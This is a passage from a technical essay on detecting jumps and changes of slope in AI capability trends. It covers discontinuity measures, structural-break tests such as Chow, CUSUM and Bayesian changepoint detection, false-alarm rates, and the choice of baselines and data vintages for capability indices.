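Because the formula divides by the past rate, a jump from a nearly flat trend counts as many years of progress. In AI Impacts' altitude records, a balloon that reached 4,000 metres in 1784 was 1,032 years ahead of the trend. Pellets launched in 1957 were 864,000 kilometres up after a day, yet they were only 35 years ahead. The record had hardly risen for centuries before balloons, but rockets had made the trend much steeper by 1957.

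The measured size of a jump depends just as much on the shape of the curve used to extrapolate the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential extrapolation of Royal Navy warship size. With a hyperbolic curve, which steepens continuously, it was 11 or 13 years ahead, depending on the measure of size. The warship record from 1637 to 1876 contains 11 discontinuities in tonnage under the usual extrapolation and none under the hyperbolic one. A hyperbolic curve is more flexible in fitting an accelerating series, so its better fit does not prove that the jumps were illusory. But an analyst who picks the curve after seeing the data can make most jumps of this size appear or disappear.

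AI Impacts' thresholds are too high for a field that moves as fast as AI. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, ten years of progress would multiply it about 145,000-fold. To qualify as a discontinuity, a model would have to take the frontier from one-hour tasks to tasks that would take a person about 70 years of work. The absence of 10-year jumps in AI is therefore weak evidence against jumps worth several months.

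### Steady progress in six areas of algorithms

Most of AI Impacts' cases are machines or materials. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) had earlier examined software for logical satisfiability problems, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation, and machine learning. Improvement in these areas was mostly incremental and fairly smooth on a scale of years. Chess programs gained about 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale over four decades. Go programs improved by about one handicap stone a year over three decades. The largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades.

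These series include gains from faster hardware, which accounted for roughly half of the improvement in chess and Go. Across the tasks Grace studied, better algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware.

An index that averages many benchmarks can rise steadily even when performance on one of them jumps. In competitions for satisfiability solvers, for example, performance improved by 5% to 15% a year, but the gains on individual problems varied widely.

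Grace also found that choosing problems after the fact made progress look faster. Retrospective surveys of satisfiability solvers showed significantly faster improvement than the competitions did. Grace therefore puts more trust in competitions and in problems that researchers singled out early.

The measurements in this history are too far apart to rule out small jumps. The satisfiability results came from competitions in 2007, 2009 and 2011. If a solver had made five months' worth of progress in a single day in 2008, the two-year totals would hardly show it. Grace's evidence counts against the idea that single insights regularly produce many years of progress at once, but smaller jumps could have been common.

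### Five months ahead of the trend

A jump of roughly that size appeared in Anthropic's results in April 2026. Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adds unpublished benchmarks, so outsiders cannot compare these scores with the public ones. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a straight line through eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line, and Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, scored about 1.0 above it.

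- For Mythos Preview, 5.8 / 13.6 is 0.43 years, or about five months.
- For Opus 4.7, 1.0 / 13.6 is 0.07 years, or just under a month. Anthropic considers this within the error bars of the old trend.

In his blog post *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi describes Opus 4.7 as almost exactly on the line and attributes Mythos Preview's lead to its greater size.

Other figures for the same jump are larger, mainly because they include progress that was expected anyway. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's chart that scores rose by about 8 points in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, a gain that would normally have taken about six months. Its headline figure of 8.6 months comes from multiplying those two months by the highest slope ratio on the chart. At the old trend of 13.6 points a year, scores would have risen by about 2.3 points in that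 time. The remaining 5.7 points nearly match the distance that Anthropic reports.

The five-month estimate is still approximate. Forecasting AI Futures cites a past rate of 15.7 points a year from the earlier system card for Mythos Preview, and at that rate 5.8 points equal only 4.4 months of progress. The estimate also depends on the release date, since the same model would have been two months further ahead of the trend if Anthropic had announced it two months earlier.

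The largest source of error may be the score itself. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely. It describes the error bars as quite large, and says that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could give the model's strengths more or less weight. In the later system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic calculated scores from 11 evaluations instead of 25. Mythos Preview scored 158.3 on this smaller set, compared with the roughly 161 that Forecasting AI Futures had read off the original chart. Comparing the new score with the old trend line would cut the jump almost in half. But Opus 4.7 scored 154.1 on the smaller set, so the gap between the two models was 4.2 points, close to the 4.5 that the earlier distances imply. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.7 changed less than its absolute score, which is a good reason to take a model's score and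 its trend line from the same edition of an index.

### Telling a jump from a change of slope

When Mythos Preview was the newest frontier model, its score could not show whether Anthropic's rate of progress had changed. A line from the last model on the old trend to the new one has a slope, but that slope depends on how long the company happened to wait between releases. If a model on the old trend comes out, a jump worth J months follows, and progress then continues at the old rate, the slope ratio T months after the earlier model is

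1 + J / T

With a one-off jump of 5.1 months, the ratio falls from 3.6 after two months to 1.4 after a year and 1.2 after two years, even though the underlying rate never changes. A lasting doubling of the rate would keep the ratio near 2. A one-off jump can therefore produce a high ratio for a short time, which is one reason a ratio as high as 4.3, the top of Anthropic's range for Mythos Preview, is weak evidence of a lasting speed-up.

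The scores of later models can distinguish between the possibilities. The table shows the score of Anthropic's next model relative to Mythos Preview, assuming an old rate of 13.6 points a year.

| Months after Mythos Preview | Return to the old line | Jump, then the old rate | Doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.4 | +3.4 | +6.8 |
| 6 | +1.0 | +6.8 | +13.6 |
| 12 | +7.8 | +13.6 | +27.2 |

A return to the old line would mean that Mythos Preview was an outlier, which Forecasting AI Futures considered likely. For example, if Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of compute for this one model, its lead could shrink as compute returned to trend.

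An analysis restricted to frontier models would be slow to detect such a return. For about five months, a model on the old trend would score below Mythos Preview, so it would not count as a frontier model. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 both scored lower than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's slope ratio stayed the same when it added them. Including them would not show whether progress had returned to the old trend either, because they belong to a series of smaller models. Opus 4.7 shows that this series was still on its old trend in April 2026, but it came out too soon after Mythos Preview to show whether the larger model would speed up Anthropic's later research.

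Large jumps have often coincided with slope changes, so a large jump does not make a slope change less likely. In 1987 a new material raised the maximum temperature of superconductors by the equivalent of 140 years of progress, and the yearly gain went from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin. The Fairey Delta 2 aircraft set an airspeed record in 1956 that was 19 years ahead of the trend, and the yearly gain rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour. AI Impacts could identify these rate changes because it had data from the years that followed.

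Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 introduced its next models of this larger class on 9 June 2026, two months after Mythos Preview. After only two months, the score expected if progress returned to its old rate after the jump is just 2.3 points below the score expected if the rate doubled. That gap is less than half the size of the original jump, and an equally large error in Mythos Preview's score could make one case look like the other. The comparison becomes much more reliable once there are two or more later frontier models several months apart, because the rate of progress between them does not depend on how far ahead Mythos Preview was.

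## Statistical tests for a change of slope

Once several models have come out on each side of a suspected break, an analyst can calculate how often an unchanged trend would produce such a large difference in slope by chance. The calculation is simplest when the analyst fixed the date of the break in advance. If the date is unknown, or if the analyst repeats the test after every release, a false break is more likely, so the analyst needs stronger evidence to conclude that the slope changed.

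### A date fixed in advance

The economist Gregory Chow proposed the standard test for a known date in 1960. The analyst fits one line to the whole series, then separate lines to the data before and after the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the question is whether they fit better than luck would explain:

F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 4)]

S is the sum of squared residuals around the single line, S₁ and S₂ are the sums around the two separate lines, and n is the number of points. The 2 is the number of extra coefficients, an intercept and a slope, and n − 4 is the degrees of freedom left after fitting all four coefficients.

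Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models that set records on the Epoch Capabilities Index, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A single line fitted to their scores rises by 14.2 points a year, with residuals of about 1.2 points. If an analyst had decided beforehand to test for a change at the start of 2026, they would find a slope of 13.1 points a year before that date and 18.6 after it, an apparent speed-up of 42%. Fitting separate lines to the two periods reduces the sum of squared residuals from 14.7 to 10.8, which gives an F statistic of 1.6. With 13 models, F has to exceed 4.3 to be significant at the 5% level, and an unchanged trend would give a value of 1.6 or more about a quarter of the time.

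The Chow test assumes that the errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same variance in both periods. It also assumes that the analyst chose the date without looking at the scores. A jump can produce a high F, as can a change of slope, because the two lines do not have to meet at that date.

### Searching for the date

An analyst with no particular date in mind could run the Chow test at every possible date and report the strongest result. The table shows the test results for some of the possible splits of Epoch AI's 13 models.

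| First model after the split | Slope before | Slope after | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro (June 2025) | 15.6 | 15.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 14.0 | 18.3 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 12.7 | 17.4 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | 13.1 | 18.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 13.1 | 15.0 | 2.2 |

Of the eight ways to split the series with at least three models on each side, the split before GPT-5 Pro gives the highest F. If the analyst had fixed that date in advance, an unchanged trend would produce an F this high only 6% of the time. But picking the best of eight splits makes a false alarm more likely. If the eight tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 34%. The tests share most of their data, so the actual chance is lower than that but well above 5%. By the same logic, the probability that an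 unchanged trend would produce a best F this high is between 6% and 51%.

The table also shows that a change in level can be mistaken for a change in slope. The line that begins with GPT-5 Pro starts 1.7 points below the end of the earlier line, so part of its steep slope is a recovery from a weak start. The split before GPT-5.4 Pro has an F of 2.2 despite a small change in slope, because scores jumped by 1.7 points there.

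In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews showed how to correct for the search. His supremum test takes the highest F over all candidate dates, except those near the ends of the series, and compares it with the distribution of such maxima when no break has occurred. In large samples, a test of two coefficients needs an F of about 3.0 at a single date, but about 5.9 when the search covers the middle 70% of the series. These thresholds assume that the explanatory variable has no trend, whereas a line of progress uses time as the explanatory variable. For AI data it is safer to simulate many series without a break, find the strongest candidate in each, and count how often it is at least as strong as the one in the real data. The *TasteVal* figure of 12% for the break candidate of 11 December 2025 is a frequency of this kind.

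In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed a method for series that may contain more than one break. For each possible number of breaks, it finds the dates that minimise the squared residuals, then tests whether each additional break improves the fit by more than chance would. The method needs a reasonable number of observations between breaks. A common minimum is 15% of the sample. For 13 models, that is only two per segment, and a line always fits two points perfectly.

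A test for one break can give misleading results if there were two. If progress sped up in 2024 and again in 2026, the best single split might fall between those dates, and its slope ratio would not measure either change.

### Letting an information criterion decide

Piecewise regression fits lines that meet at one or more estimated break dates. To decide whether a break is worth including, analysts often use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters:

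BIC = n × ln(S / n) + p × ln(n)

S is again the sum of squared residuals, p is the number of estimated parameters, and the model with the lowest score is preferred. Epoch AI used the BIC in its 2026 analysis of four capability metrics to choose between a single line and a line with one bend.

The 13 record-setting models show how close the decision can be:

| Description of the trend | Parameters | Squared residuals | BIC |
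|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 14.7 | 6.7 |
| Two lines that meet | 4 | 10.4 | 7.4 |
| Two lines with a gap | 5 | 8.0 | 6.5 |

If the two lines have to meet, the best-fitting bend is in late October 2025, where the slope rises from 12.6 to 17.3 points a year, but a single line with no bend has a better BIC. If the lines can have a gap between them, the model with a break has a slightly better BIC. Whether progress appears to have sped up therefore depends on a modelling choice that many readers would not notice. The BIC also counts the break date as one ordinary parameter, although searching over dates gives the fit more freedom than that. With a heavier penalty for the date, the single line would have the better score in both comparisons.

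The BIC assumes independent errors and works best in large samples. Unlike Andrews's test, it does not hold the false-alarm rate at a chosen level.

Epoch AI relied mainly on forecasting accuracy instead. It fitted each candidate curve to the data up to some date, measured how well the curve predicted the following six months, and repeated this after adding each new observation. To check how robust the ranking was, it repeated the comparison leaving out one observation at a time, or a tenth of the daily data. It counted a curve as nearly as good as the best one if it forecast better in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI describes this check as approximate and not a formal test, so the 5% is not a false-alarm rate.

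### Testing after every release

A monitoring system has to test for a break each time a new model appears. *Monitoring Structural Change* (Chu, White and Stinchcombe, 1996) explains that ordinary tests are unsuitable for this because they are designed to be run once. Each run has some chance of a false alarm, and an analyst who keeps repeating the test will, with probability one, eventually report a break that never happened.

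Repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose an analyst tests at the 5% level whether the average of some measurements differs from zero, and repeats the test each time another batch of the same size is added. If the true average is zero, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty.

Chu and colleagues proposed two monitoring procedures that limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, at least when the historical sample is large. Their fluctuation procedure repeatedly re-estimates the trend and compares it with the historical estimate. Their CUSUM (cumulative sum) procedure adds up forecast errors. Positive and negative errors roughly cancel while the trend is unchanged, but after a break most errors have the same sign, so the total grows until it crosses a boundary.

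A simplified version treats the old trend line as exactly known. The analyst divides each new error by its normal size s, and reports a break when the total after n new models goes beyond this boundary in either direction:

√[(m + n) × (6.0 + ln((m + n) / m))]

Here m is the number of models in the baseline period. If the errors are independent and normal and no break occurs, the chance of crossing this boundary is at most 5%, no matter how long monitoring continues.

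Suppose m is 12, a record-setting model appears every two months, and the rate doubles from 13.6 to 27.2 points a year. The next three models should be about 2.3, 4.5 and 6.8 points above the old line. If s is 1 point, the total reaches 13.6 at the third model, above the boundary of 9.7, so the typical delay is six months. If s is 3 points, the total crosses only at the fifth model, after ten months.

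Chu and colleagues found that detection also depends on when the break occurs. If 12 models had appeared on the old trend before the same doubling, the boundary would already have moved outward. With s at 3 points, detection would then take about 12 months instead of 10.

Monitoring assumes that the historical period contains no break. A baseline that spans the 2024 speed-up would violate this assumption. Its single slope would be too low for recent progress, so new models would push the cumulative sum towards the alarm boundary even if the recent trend had not changed. A CUSUM alarm also cannot distinguish a jump from a change of slope.

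### The probability of a recent break

A Bayesian method gives the probability of a break directly. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) tracks the run length, the time since the last change point. At each new observation, the run length either grows by one or drops to zero. The method updates the probability of each possible run length based on how likely the new observation would be under that run length.

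The analyst has to supply a hazard function, the probability of a change at each run length. Suppose a new score is 2.5 standard deviations above the old trend, and that scores after a break would be centred on the same forecast but with five times the standard deviation. The probability that this score begins a new run is 31% if the hazard is 10% per release, and 8% if the hazard is 2%. With a long series the data soon outweigh this choice, but analysts of AI progress usually want an answer after two or three models.

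Adams and MacKay also treat the parameters before and after a change as independent. Taken literally, this means an analyst would have to estimate the new rate of progress without using the old one. According to *Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals* (2023), the method also assumes that the observations within each run are independent draws from the same distribution. Rising capability scores do not meet this assumption, but an analyst can apply the method to deviations from a trend line, provided that these are independent, or model each run as a separate line.

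### Three releases in six months

The precision of a slope depends on the scatter of the scores and on how far apart in time they are:

standard error of the slope = s / √[sum of (t − average t)²]

If three models come out at months 0, 3 and 6, the times are 0, 0.25 and 0.5 years, and the sum of squares is 0.125. The standard error is therefore about 2.8 × s points a year. Against an old trend of 13.6 points a year, a doubling adds another 13.6:

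- If s is 1 point, the standard error is 2.8 points a year. The increase is 4.8 standard errors, so the doubling is clear.
- If s is 3 points, the standard error is 8.5 points a year. The increase is only 1.6 standard errors, and the 95% interval for the new slope runs from about 11 to 44 points a year. It includes both the old rate and a tripling.

These figures ignore any error in the old slope. For Epoch AI's 13 models, that error is about 0.6 points a year, so including it would hardly change the result.

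The example also assumes that the analyst already knows s from older data. If the analyst had to estimate s from the three new models alone, the increase would have to exceed 12.7 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, and even the clear case would fail the test. The threshold is this high because fitting a line to three points leaves almost no information about the scatter.

More releases within the same six months reduce the standard error only slightly. Five evenly spaced models instead of three lower it from 2.8 × s to 2.5 × s. Spreading three models over a year halves it to 1.4 × s, because the two trends have more time to separate.

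Real AI scores seem to fall between the two cases. Their scatter around Epoch AI's line is 1.2 points, close to the favourable case. But the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, 159.3 to 165.8, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 points, compared with about 1.1 for GPT-5 Pro, released eight months earlier. The individual scores may be less certain than the scatter suggests because they share many errors, for example if a misjudged benchmark moves several models in the same direction. If the newest scores had independent errors of 2 points, a doubling would be only 2.4 standard errors after six months.

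Epoch AI's forecast band for the next record-setting model allows for these errors. To calculate it, Epoch AI refits the trend to 500 resampled versions of the index and adds the scatter around each line. On 9 June 2026, the upper end of the 90% band was 5 points above the trend. If the rate of progress had doubled that day, a typical model would not have risen above the band until about mid-November, five months later.

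### Records, shared errors and random walks

Most tests assume that errors are independent and as likely to be low as high. Record scores violate this assumption, because among models of similar ability, the one with the luckiest measurement is most likely to set the record. The highest score among five equally good models is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the true level, and the highest among twenty is 1.9 above. If companies started to release four times as many equally good models, the record would therefore rise by about 0.7 standard deviations without any model being better. With a standard deviation of 3 points, that rise equals nearly two months of progress at 13.6 points a year.

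More frequent releases can also give one period more data points and more weight in the fit. Epoch AI repeated its 2026 analysis with three other datasets. The first contained the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The second carried the best score forward day by day. The third joined successive records with straight lines, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same for all four datasets.

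Errors in neighbouring models may also be related, for instance because their developers used similar methods or the same benchmarks determined their scores. If each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, 12 observations give about as precise an average as four independent ones. Using a test that assumes independent errors will therefore produce too many breaks. Successive residuals in Epoch AI's series of 13 models have a correlation close to zero, but with so few points a true correlation of 0.5 could easily go unnoticed.

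Random walks, such as the one Farmer and Lafond used for technology costs, are even harder to test for a change of slope. Because the shocks never fade, a run of favorable ones can look like faster growth even though the underlying drift stays the same. Two separate lines will often fit such a series much better than one, so a standard Chow test will often indicate a break where there is none.

Economists have had the same problem with national output. In 1982 Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser examined 14 long American economic series with a version of the Dickey–Fuller test, which checks whether a series tends to return to its trend after a shock. They could rule out a random walk for almost none of them. Perron replied in 1989 that this test often fails to rule out a random walk when a series has a stable trend with a single break. After he allowed for a fall in level in 1929 or slower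 growth after the 1973 oil shock, most of the series appeared to return to a trend.

Perron had treated those dates as known, and critics objected that he had picked them knowing the history. In 1992 Eric Zivot and Andrews estimated the break date from the data instead and raised the threshold to account for the search. This weakened the evidence against a random walk for many of the series. Economists disagreed even with a century of yearly data, so 13 AI models are unlikely to settle which description is correct.

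The choice between a fixed trend line and a random walk strongly affects how quickly evidence of a break builds up. Around a fixed trend line, going from three models over six months to five models over a year cuts the standard error of the slope from 2.8 × s to 1.3 × s. In a random walk whose yearly shocks have standard deviation K, the standard error of a growth rate measured over T years is K / √T, regardless of how many models come out in that time, so going from six months to a year cuts it by only 29%. With K at 6 points, a doubling of the growth rate from 13.6 points a year would be an increase of 1.6 standard errors after six months, 2.3 after a year and 3.2 after two years.

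### A detector tested on simulated progress

Ho and colleagues tested their detector on artificial data in which they knew whether and when progress had sped up. The simulated models improved at the real frontier's rate of 0.55 units a year until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, when the rate increased by a set factor. The difficulty of new benchmarks kept rising at the old rate. One example setting had 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks. Each model was tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and only scores between 5% and 95% counted.

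The detector's only input was these scores. It estimated the capability index and fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models, searching for the best date for the bend. It then compared the slope ratio with its threshold.

The researchers varied the size of the acceleration, the amount of noise and the share of models that sped up:

| Variation | Effect on detection |
|---|---|
| Rate of progress rises 2, 4 or 8 times | Little difference in detection time |
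| Noise rises from half the baseline level to 4 times it | Detection takes 4.1 times as long on average |
| All models speed up, compared with a quarter of them | Detection is 27% faster |

With moderate noise and all models speeding up, the detector found a doubling within two to three months. When there was no acceleration, it falsely reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. This rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period.

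Epoch AI's summary of the research says that the method can "reliably" detect a twofold speed-up within two to three months, but does not mention the false alarms. If there is a 10% chance that the pace of progress doubled in a given period, and the method detects every real doubling, then with a false-alarm rate of 38%, only 23% of its positive results would be correct. Even at 14%, the lowest rate in the simulations, fewer than half would be correct.

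The detector's speed and its false alarms probably have the same cause. Soon after a possible break, the new slope is estimated from very little data and can be far too high by chance. With three frontier models in three months, its standard error would be 5.7 × s. At s = 1.2 points, the scatter around Epoch AI's real trend, a doubling of the slope would be a change of only about two standard errors. A detector that reacts this quickly will catch many real accelerations, but noise will often trigger it too. This may also explain why the size of the acceleration mattered so little in the simulations.

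A change of slope could be harder to detect in real data than in the simulations. The simulations used independent, normally distributed noise, but three of the four tests Ho and colleagues ran on their real residuals rejected a normal distribution. Epoch AI also points out that a real acceleration may be gradual, whereas the detector is designed to find a single bend.

Ho and colleagues describe their method as ad hoc, with a high false-alarm rate. They recommend using it alongside other evidence to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, and suggest that methods from time-series analysis or sequential testing could be more reliable. Anthropic has since adapted their method to its own models.

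### Fewer false alarms or a shorter delay

Raising any detector's threshold for departures from the baseline reduces false alarms, but a real acceleration then takes longer to reach it. Suppose an analyst reports a break whenever a single model scores more than a set threshold above a known trend of 13.6 points a year. If the rate doubles, the typical score moves away from the old trend line by about 1.1 points a month. The table shows how long the typical score takes to reach the threshold, assuming six releases a year with independent, normal errors.

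| False alarms per release | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Delay if s is 1 point | Delay if s is 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 1.5 months | 4.4 months |
| 1% | 6% | 2.1 months | 6.2 months |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.7 months | 8.2 months |

Cutting the yearly risk of a false alarm from 26% to 0.6% delays detection by just over a month if the scores are precise and by almost four months if they are noisy. Better measurement therefore helps more than a better threshold, because it can reduce both false alarms and delay. Waiting for the next release could add as much as two months to the delay.

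The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If an alarm only prompts researchers to run more tests, a false one wastes some time and money, and a sensitive threshold makes sense. If an alarm halts a training run, the same false-alarm rate could be unacceptable. A company could use a sensitive detector but require confirmation from another measure before taking disruptive action. If the detector had a false-alarm rate of 38% and the second measure had one of 10%, both would raise a false alarm only about 4% of the time, provided their errors were independent.

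## Setting the baseline before the data arrive

A test has its stated false-alarm rate only if the analyst settles the details before seeing the results. An analyst who can still choose between two metrics, two sets of models and two reference periods has eight analyses to pick from, and reporting the most striking one raises the false-alarm rate, just as searching for a break date does. Even an honest analyst can do this, because most of the options are defensible and the arguments for whichever one gave the more interesting result tend to look better afterwards.

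### Choices that can create or hide a break

Progress can speed up on one kind of task and not on another, so the choice of metric can determine whether a speed-up appears. In Epoch AI's 2026 comparison, three metrics showed a speed-up and a fourth showed none. A baseline that uses an index has to list the index's benchmarks, because the set changes over time. It also has to state how many benchmark results a model needs before it gets a score. Epoch AI normally requires four, but accepted three for models from before 2023 to extend its series further back.

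A baseline can use public models, whose scores outsiders can check, or internal models, which show progress earlier. The lag between the two can change. Suppose a company releases each model two months after finishing it, and this lag gradually grows to five months over a year of research. Twelve months of internal progress then take 15 months to reach the public, so the public rate of progress falls by 20% even though the company's researchers are making progress as fast as before.

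Comparing an internal series with a public one is even riskier. According to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's in-house version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 for Epoch AI's version. The internal rate is 17% higher, but the two figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index, so the gap is not evidence of a speed-up.

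An analyst who tracks only frontier models has to decide how large a lead counts as a record. In Epoch AI's series, GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in its score. Requiring a lead of at least one point removes three of the 13 record-setting reasoning models (o3-pro, GPT-5 Pro and Claude Fable 5). The overall slope barely changes, at 14.1 points a year, but the apparent speed-up at the start of 2026 grows from 42% to 90%. Claude Fable 5 was the last point in the series and only slightly above the one before, so leaving it out makes the later line much steeper.

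If the baseline curve already bends upwards, some acceleration counts as normal. Suppose the yearly gain rises from 14 to 20 points over three years. That is a 43% speed-up against a straight-line baseline, but no departure from a curve whose yearly gain grows by 2 points each year. Neither baseline is wrong in itself, but the analyst has to choose one before knowing which will better fit the next models.

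The range of normal error can matter as much as the trend line in deciding whether a new score counts as a break. For 3 September 2026, Epoch AI's trend line gives a score of 165.3, and its 90% band for a new frontier model runs from 162.0 to 170.8. A cruder band of two standard deviations, based only on the scatter of 1.2 points around the line, would have an upper limit of 167.7. A model that scored 169 would therefore count as a break under the cruder band, even though it falls within Epoch AI's.

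The decision rule has to specify how often the analyst will test, because repeated tests produce more false alarms. It also has to set a deadline and define a negative result. Otherwise, an analyst who hopes to find an acceleration can keep waiting for a release that shows one.

### Data vintages

A data vintage is the version of a dataset that existed on a particular date. The term comes from economics, where statistical agencies go on revising their figures for national output long after first publishing them. Capability indices have vintages too. Globaia, a website that charts the Epoch index, explains that Epoch AI refits all the scores whenever it adds models and benchmarks, so earlier ones can shift by a few points. Two editions of the index show how this can affect a trend:

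| Model | Release | Edition with data to December 2025 | Edition of 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 152.0 | 153.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | no score | 155.1 |

In the older edition, Gemini 3 Pro was the best model at the end of 2025, 4.0 points above GPT-5. In the newer edition, GPT-5.2 Pro had overtaken it and was 5.1 points above GPT-5, so measured progress over the same five months of 2025 is 27% greater. Some of the difference may come from the pre-2023 models that Epoch AI had added to the older edition, although Epoch found that adding them hardly changed the rankings.

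An analyst can freeze the index so that a revision doesn't look like a break. The analyst keeps each benchmark's difficulty D and slope a as they stood on a given date, and calculates each new model's capability from its scores on those benchmarks. Earlier capability estimates then never change, but new models eventually become too capable for the frozen benchmarks to measure.

The other way is to rerun the analysis for each past date, using only the edition that existed then. This shows what an analyst could have known, but it requires an archive of every edition. Without archives, historical tests make a method look better than it was. Epoch AI's forecasting comparison excluded later models when fitting each curve, but it took all its scores from a single edition, so even the fits to early data used scores that later results had helped determine.

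Every edition of Epoch AI's scale gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150. The rate between them is therefore fixed at 20 points in 413 days, or 17.7 points a year, and any correction has to change other models' scores instead. Suppose new benchmarks show that the real gap between these two models was 10% larger than previously thought, while the real gap between GPT-5 and a later model was estimated correctly. A later model that had scored 167 would then score 165.5.

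Epoch AI also scaled its separate mathematics index to these two anchors, so both indices necessarily show the same average pace between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. This match is not evidence that either index is right.

Methods change as well as data. After feedback on its 2024 break analysis, Epoch AI corrected the way it joined the two trend lines. The correction changed the slopes by about 0.1 points a year and moved the estimated break by one day, from 9 to 8 April 2024. Epoch AI published an erratum, so readers can see that the correction made little difference.

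### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI gave its GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 in September 2026. The gain is 17 points in 392 days, or 15.8 points a year. Whether this is fast depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Points a year | Slope ratio of GPT-5 to Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning record-setters, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Frontier before April 2024 | 8.3 | 1.9 |
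| Straight line from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 9.9 | 1.6 |
| Reasoning record-setters up to GPT-5 | 14.0 | 1.1 |
| Frontier after April 2024 | 15.5 | 1.0 |

Progress was nearly twice as fast as before April 2024, but in line with the rate after that. Both comparisons are correct, because the later baseline already includes the acceleration of 2024. The line from GPT-4 to GPT-5 includes part of that acceleration, so it gives a ratio in between that describes neither period.

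Progress after April 2024 was 1.85 times as fast as before, and progress from GPT-5 to Astra was 1.02 times as fast as that. Multiplying the two gives the combined ratio of 1.9. Nearly all of the excess over the old baseline therefore dates from 2024, but someone who saw only the combined ratio might easily mistake it for evidence of a speedup in 2026.

The baseline rates are uncertain too. Epoch AI's 90% intervals are 6 to 11 points a year before the break and 13 to 18 after it. With Astra's rate held at 15.8, the ratio could range from 1.4 to 2.6 against the older period and from 0.9 to 1.2 against the newer one. The choice of reference period matters more than this uncertainty because the two ranges do not overlap.

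A rate calculated from two models also depends heavily on which two the analyst picks. Starting from GPT-5 Pro, which came out two months after GPT-5 and scored almost the same, raises the rate to 18.4 points a year. An error of 2 points in Astra's score would change the rate measured from GPT-5 by 1.9 points a year. The comparison can rule out a doubling of the pace since 2025, but not a modest speed-up or slowdown.

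The table also mixes vintages. The rates before and after April 2024 come from the older edition, while the two series of record-setters and the GPT-4 score come from the September edition. Astra's most reliable comparison is with the earlier reasoning models, which share its period of development and have nearly the same vintage. That comparison gives a ratio of 1.1.

### Fixed and rolling reference periods

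A fixed reference period always covers the same dates. Anterola and colleagues insist on one because it allows the whole acceleration to be measured, including the part that arrived in small steps. A fixed period also suits a safety policy meant to limit how fast capabilities arrive, because developers need time for precautions even when everyone is used to the pace.

A rolling reference period moves forward with the data, so it can show whether the pace of progress has changed recently, which a fixed baseline cannot do once models score far above it. Extended to September 2026, the non-reasoning trend reaches about 145 points. Astra is 22 points above that, a lead of more than three years at 6.4 points a year. An alarm based on that line would go off for every new frontier model, whether or not the pace had changed again. The older data are also weaker, with wide error ranges and few benchmarks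 for models from before 2023.

The weakness of a rolling baseline is that it forgets. Suppose an analyst compares the latest 12 months with the 24 months before them, and the pace doubles permanently from 8 to 16 points a year:

| Months since the doubling | Latest 12 months | Previous 24 months | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 16 | 8 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 16 | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 16 | 12 | 1.3 |
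| 36 | 16 | 16 | 1.0 |

With a threshold of 1.5, an alarm starts after six months and stops after 20, although progress never slows. The ratio shows the full doubling only at month 12.

Since the two kinds of baseline are suited to different questions, an analyst can report both and decide in advance which one triggers action. A third option is to keep the reference period fixed until the test indicates a break, then begin a new fixed period at a stated date. This avoids permanent alarms and leaves a record of each change. But if the break was a false alarm, the new baseline will be based on a short run of releases that did well by chance, and its slope will probably be too steep.

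### Forecasts made in advance

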